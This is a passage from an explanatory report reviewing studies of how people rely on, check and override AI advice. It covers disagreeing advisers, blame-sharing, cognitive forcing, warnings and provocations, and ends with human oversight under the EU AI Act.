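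Teams were more cautious about changing their answers when the AIs disagreed. They switched 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same right answer, but 45% of the time when the AIs gave different answers. Some of this caution was sensible, because a team's first answer could be right. When a team started with a wrong answer and at least one AI gave the right one, the team failed to adopt it 0.7% of the time if the AIs agreed and 6.2% of the time if they disagreed.

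Teams did much worse when one AI repeated their mistake and the other had the right answer. They kept the wrong answer in 20 of these 31 cases, including 17 of the 21 in which they had been confident. When neither AI supported their mistake, confident teams kept it only 8% of the time. The mistakes that an AI repeated may have been unusually tempting, and the study observed these cases rather than creating them at random. Still, a second adviser who shares a person's error can evidently make that person less open to correction.

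One researcher watched recordings to see how teams chose when they revised an answer and the AIs disagreed. When at least one available answer was right, teams relied on their own knowledge about three quarters of the time, and 91% of those choices were right. Choices based on the AIs' stated confidence were right only 55% of the time, though there were only about 11 of them.

### Judging how good each adviser is

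The quiz players had to learn which AIs were good while playing. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, found that telling people their advisers' accuracy is not enough to solve this problem.

In two experiments, 89 people judged which way dots were moving on a screen and rated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's judgement and confidence, and gave a final answer. Each participant made 54 decisions with each of seven advisers, one adviser at a time. One adviser was right 20 percentage points more often than the participant, and another 20 points less often. Two were as accurate as the participant but more or less confident. Two differed in how well their confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. The last adviser resembled the participant in all these respects.

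The researchers compared each final answer with the best possible answer from combining all the available information according to Bayes' rule. Participants adjusted to the advisers, and their accuracy generally improved after advice. However, they took too little account of the differences between advisers and gave too much weight to their own judgement and confidence. Their answers fell furthest short of the best possible ones with the better advisers, who had the most useful advice to offer.

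In the first experiment, people had to work out the advisers' qualities from feedback after each decision. In the second, people learned from the researchers how accurate and how well calibrated they and the adviser were, but the errors persisted. Zonca and colleagues conclude that people have trouble applying their general knowledge of an adviser to a particular decision. For example, a recruiter may accept that a system is usually better than she is but still think that one applicant after another is an exception.

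Carlo Reverberi, one of the researchers, says in the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) that people need help judging how much weight each piece of advice deserves in a given decision. The study's participants never had to choose between two conflicting advisers. But someone making that choice also has to apply general knowledge to a particular case, and has to do so for each adviser.

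### Looking at the advisers' reasons

Advisers can agree on a decision for different reasons. Suppose one system recommends rejecting an applicant because he has no driving licence, and another because he has a gap in his employment. If the recruiter knows that the job no longer involves driving, she should discount the first recommendation. If she only counted recommendations, she would count two against him even though only one was based on a relevant reason.

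Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied whether people prefer an adviser who shares their decision or their reasons. The 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. For someone who put caring for others above achievement, they might have argued as follows:

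- *Same decision and reasons:* keep the family time, because being there is how you care for your children.
- *Same decision, different reasons:* keep the family time, because you will be free for a bigger offer later.
- *Different decision, same reasons:* take the promotion, because the money will help you care for your children.

In 40% of cases, participants chose the adviser who shared their reasons but recommended the other decision. They chose the adviser who matched both their reasons and their decision in 31% of cases, and the one who matched only their decision in 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative that appeals to something they already care about.

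The study's design could also explain this result. Two advisers recommended the decision that a participant's values favoured and only one recommended the other, so only people who wanted the favoured recommendation could divide their choices between advisers. Participants also never said what they would do themselves, so the "different" decision may often have been the one they preferred.

The preference did not carry over to new tasks, where no adviser was reliably more popular. Participants chose not to consult any adviser in 12% of cases and refused to let any adviser act for them in 38%. The dilemmas had no right answers, and the study did not measure whether anyone reconsidered a decision. It therefore can't show that people think harder when an adviser gives familiar reasons for an unwelcome conclusion.

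### Choosing someone to share the blame

People may also prefer an adviser who can take some of the blame. In one experiment, participants imagined being on a company board making an investment decision or on a committee for clinical trials, and could choose a human or an algorithmic adviser. Some read a disclaimer that prevented them from sharing responsibility with the adviser.

Participants held the human adviser more responsible than the algorithm, and the disclaimer lowered their ratings of the human's responsibility but not the algorithm's. How responsible they held the human helped explain which adviser they chose, while the algorithm's responsibility mattered relatively little. People seem to see a human adviser as better protection from blame, perhaps because an algorithm carries little responsibility to begin with.

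An invented example shows how this motive can lead someone to the less accurate adviser. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and a colleague 70%. If the recruiter follows the system and is wrong, she bears 10 units of blame. If she follows the colleague and is wrong, he takes some of the blame and she bears only 6. The blame she can expect is:

system: 0.20 × 10 = 2.0

colleague: 0.30 × 6 = 1.8

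She has reason to choose the colleague, even though he is wrong more often. If a disclaimer left her with all 10 units of blame, she could expect 3.0 units from following his advice, and she would do better with the system.

The experiment does not show that people knowingly gave up accuracy in this way. They may have expected an adviser who can be blamed to take more care. Participants also rated the advisers' trustworthiness and responsibility before choosing, which may have prompted them to think about blame. The decisions were hypothetical, so participants had no real blame to share.

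In Hüholt and Szech's donation experiments, people delegated more often to an AI than to a person, which seems to contradict this result. But those who delegated to a person were more likely to say they wanted to hand over responsibility.

A recruiter who wants protection from blame may ask for a second opinion without wanting to learn from it. She can stop asking as soon as someone agrees with her, and she is then likely to have a defence for her decision without knowing any better whether it is right.

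### What a second adviser has to add

Suppose the recruiter's main system is right on 90 of 100 applicants, and she adds another that is right on 80. If their mistakes are independent, the systems will disagree on 26 applicants. The main system will be right on 18 of these and wrong on 8, so if she can't check the applications, she should follow it every time. If she sided with the weaker system in a random half of the disagreements, she would correct 4 mistakes and introduce 9.

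The weaker system can still help by showing her where to look. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that her checks correct half of the wrong advice and spoil 2% of the right advice. If she checked all 100 applications, she would gain about 3.2 right decisions. If she checked only the 26 conflicts, she would gain:

8 × 0.5 − 18 × 0.02 = 3.6

She would improve her decisions slightly more with about a quarter as many checks, because she would no longer override good advice when both systems were almost certainly right.

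Most of this benefit disappears if the systems share nine of the main system's ten mistakes. They then disagree about only 12 applicants, and the main system is wrong about one of them. Checking these conflicts would gain her 1 × 0.5 − 11 × 0.02 ≈ 0.3 right decisions.

A second adviser therefore has to catch mistakes that the main one misses, and the recruiter has to treat their disagreement as a reason to examine the application. The quiz players could often respond to disagreement in a similar way because they knew the subject. The people judging film reviews in a few seconds mostly became less willing to follow the AI.

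## Designs meant to make people check advice

An employer can also keep a single system and change how the recruiter works with it. She could enter her own view before she sees the ranking, or the screen could mark where the ranking might be wrong, so that she notices possible mistakes. Showing the evidence beside each recommendation would make the advice easier to check. The employer could also put her name on the shortlist so that she feels the decision is hers and has a greater stake in it. Any of these changes might simply make her reject more advice, so a fair test has to count both the good and the bad advice she rejects.

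### Thinking before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting people just before they decide, so that they think instead of following a hunch. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people form a general opinion of an AI and apply it to everything the AI recommends, rarely examining its individual explanations.

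Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something low in carbohydrates that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. The researchers tried three forms of cognitive forcing:

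- *On demand:* participants had to click a button to see the advice. The researchers expected people who had asked for advice to pay attention to it.
- *Update:* participants answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. If the AI disagreed, they might wonder why.
- *Wait:* participants saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image. Meanwhile, they could form a guess to compare with the advice.

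For comparison, the researchers included designs that showed the advice and explanation immediately, and one design without AI. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

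Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was right on three questions out of four, a rough estimate from the rounded averages is that accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether forming a view matters more than waiting.

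Buçinca and colleagues expected people to dislike the designs that worked best. Participants found cognitive forcing more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but the drops in trust and preference were small and not significant. The main evidence of a trade-off is that people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust their design less. They may have disliked the extra effort, or they may have trusted the AI less because they had caught its mistakes.

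The researchers also measured *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. A fully correct answer required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. On questions the AI got wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among the half of participants who enjoyed thinking more. In the other half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The two halves improved about equally at finding the ingredient alone. Those who enjoyed thinking more liked cognitive forcing less than immediate advice, so they might be the most likely to switch it off if they could, even though they benefit most. The others had no clear preference.

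Most experiments on AI advice already use the *update* design, so the overreliance they find persists even when people form a view first.

### Adapting to the user's trust

A compulsory pause wastes the time of someone who is already careful. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested AI assistance that changes with the user's trust. One group answered science questions, and a group of doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions. Both groups followed the two-step procedure and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after learning the correct answer to each question.

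Trust affected how the doctors used the advice. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The researchers therefore gave some participants reasons for the AI's answer whenever their trust fell below 5, and gave others reasons why it might be wrong whenever their trust rose above 8. The supporting reasons reduced underreliance at moments of low trust by 13 to 31%, depending on the task, and the opposing reasons reduced overreliance at moments of high trust by 10 to 23%. Accuracy rose in both cases. Giving reasons every time generally helped less, and always giving supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate.

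In another experiment, participants whose trust was above 8 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could answer. This reduced overreliance, which supports Buçinca and colleagues' finding. When trust was low, participants saw a message for ten seconds before the advice, saying that the AI was thinking. This did not reduce underreliance, perhaps because they had already answered the question and may have had nothing left to think about until the advice appeared.

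The groups had only 20 or 30 people each, and the results cover only questions on which the person and the AI disagreed. Comparing moments of high or low trust is also risky, because the reasons and pauses could affect when people's trust was high or low. The supporting reasons came with a 15-second wait, which may explain part of their effect.

Using such a system at work would be difficult. Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants about their trust after every question, and could not infer it accurately enough from their behaviour. Participants also learned immediately whether the AI had been right, while recruiters don't find out that quickly.

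### Warning people about errors

A system can warn people about AI error without having any information about them. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to imagine they were clinicians and to classify tissue samples as having mostly dark or mostly light cells. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and mislabelled ten of them, all of which had the same mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its mistake.

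In the first experiment, with 175 students, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the next two, with 198 and 243 people, some read only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Warning | With the AI: warned | With the AI: not warned | Afterwards: warned | Afterwards: not warned |
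|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| General warning | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| General warning, repeated experiment | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

The warnings helped in the first two experiments, but in the third, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly while the AI was on. Participants there who never had the AI misclassified only 4% of these samples in the first phase. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still protected people from adopting the AI's mistake, because once the AI was off, only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never had it. But the warned and unwarned groups still did not differ significantly from each other.

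The wording may matter too. In the first experiment, a third group read the same information phrased as 80% of the recommendations being correct. They misclassified 20% of the samples, which was between the other two groups' rates and not clearly different from either.

Warned participants were about as accurate as the others when the AI was right. They could check a recommendation just by looking at the sample, so being suspicious did them little harm. Job applicants are harder to assess, and Kupfer and colleagues' warning did not lead to better choices.

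Participants who received no warning did not overestimate the AI's accuracy. In the first experiment, they guessed that 22% of its recommendations were wrong, when the true figure was 17%. They seem to have known that the AI made mistakes but failed to recognise them in particular samples.

### Critiques attached to the advice

A suggestion can be shown with a critique of what might be wrong with it. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) call such critiques *provocations* in *It makes you think*. They drew partly on research by Salomon, who found that asking students questions while they read led to a lasting improvement in their comprehension.

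The 24 participants used an AI tool to shortlist either charities for a grant or films for a family evening. The tool suggested criteria, such as how specific a charity's proposal was. Half the participants also saw a provocation with each criterion, for example that a more detailed proposal does not guarantee success.

Participants described thinking of new criteria, noticing gaps in the data and changing how much weight they gave a criterion. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in how similar their shortlists were, how many actions they took or how much they said they had reflected overall. The study was too small to detect moderate effects, and because the tasks had no correct answers, it can't show how provocations affect people's use of right or wrong advice.

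Participants who saw provocations agreed less that they had considered whether the AI might be wrong (an average of 3.1 against 4.1 out of 5). This was one of the few significant differences, and it was the opposite of the intended effect. They also rated the tool higher for security. With more than 30 questions, a few such differences could arise by chance, but a system that criticises its own output may well give people the impression that it has already done the checking.

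Some participants' comments about responsibility fit this explanation. One said that provocations let them think less about how to structure the data, although a provocation had prompted them to think about it. Drosos and colleagues suggest that this person felt less responsible for finding unusual cases. Another wanted to recheck the whole list in case they had missed something "because of something the AI didn't ask me." A critique of the AI's suggestions may not reveal such omission errors. A third thought that imperfect AI suggestions might be fine for a shortlist if a group made the final decision, which resembles the way people in groups leave work to one another.

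Participants also said they would pay more attention when the stakes were high. One said they would double-check work their boss might see, but were used to ignoring warning text and would probably ignore provocations that did not suggest an action.

### What happens after someone flags an error

A reviewer who has found a mistake may still let it pass if reporting it means more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people who checked figures from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. Half also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

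People who had to enter the right figure accepted more wrong figures but also more right ones, so their accuracy did not suffer. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and a fuller statistical analysis found no difference. *Bias in the Loop*, the version published in 2026, reports in its abstract that these people accepted more wrong figures, but not that they also accepted more right ones.

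They interpret the result as people avoiding work, which is plausible but not the only explanation. Someone who has to enter the right figure must look for it in the table, and may find that the AI was right. The requirement could therefore discourage some people from reporting errors and make others check more carefully.

An invented example shows how extra work could affect a reviewer who has already looked at the evidence. Let r be the chance, in her view, that the advice is wrong, S her stake in a right decision and k the extra effort of rejecting the advice. She has reason to reject it only if:

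r > ½ × (1 + k/S)

With a stake of 10 and an extra effort of 2, she has to be more than 60% sure that the advice is wrong before rejecting it. With a stake of 4, the threshold is 75%. A stronger sense of responsibility would raise the stake, S, and bring the threshold closer to 50%. Her employer could also remove the bias by requiring equal work for both choices, for example by asking her to point to the relevant evidence whether she accepts or rejects the advice. This would take longer, because she would have to do it for every case.

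Beck and colleagues suggest having some people judge the AI's output and others correct what the first group flags. They found that a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, and that people with a more negative view of AI caught more errors.

The next table compares the designs. There is little evidence of how much time each one adds, apart from the delays the researchers imposed.

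| Design | Wrong advice | Right advice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Followed less | Probably a small loss of accuracy | 30 seconds more per question with *wait* |
| Assistance adapted to trust | Followed less with opposing reasons or a pause | Followed more with supporting reasons | 10 to 15 seconds more when active |
| Warnings | Fewer errors in two of three experiments | No clear change | Not compared |
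| Provocations | Not measured | Not measured | Not compared |
| Having to enter the right figure | Accepted more | Accepted more | Not compared |

### Requiring a person to review AI output

Lawmakers also rely on people to catch the mistakes of AI systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as Vicente and Matute describe it, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the person assigned to oversee them can understand their strengths and limitations and interpret their output correctly. The overseer must also be able to override the output and stay aware of the human tendency to rely on it too much.

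These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In terms of the checking rule, a system that is easier to understand should make checks less tiring and more likely to succeed. Awareness of overreliance could make the overseer more suspicious of the advice. But the article assumes that someone who can check the output and knows why she should will make the effort. The evidence on awareness is mixed, since neither general warnings nor Skitka's training consistently reduced errors.

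An organisation might adopt a simpler rule that a named employee must approve each output, which is different from making oversight possible. There is a good case for naming someone. A rejected applicant has a person to ask for reasons, and the employer can't claim that nobody made the decision. People also tend to work harder when others can identify and evaluate their work. Reviewers may know things that the system does not, as the physicians treating sepsis did. Even a mediocre reviewer can be valuable if mistakes are rare but disastrous. A reviewer who catches three of ten such mistakes in 10,000 decisions may justify her salary, provided she doesn't spoil many good decisions.

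The main objection is that people can sign off on an output without examining it. In a study by Kupfer and colleagues, reminding people of their responsibility did not significantly increase checking. Vicente and Matute point out that current laws do not define adequate supervision, and that organisations often introduce AI so that people can make more decisions in less time. A recruiter who must approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, however responsible she feels. She may also follow the system to avoid blame for contradicting it.

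A formal review can even reduce accountability. Vicente and Matute cite research by Green and by Laux suggesting that unfounded faith in human overseers can make developers, companies and government agencies less accountable for the harm their systems cause. The recruiter might then take the blame for mistakes she had no realistic chance of catching.

An organisation could test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by planting altered items throughout a task, as Beck and colleagues propose. It would also need to count how often reviewers reject good recommendations. The planted mistakes would have to be as hard to detect as real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules.
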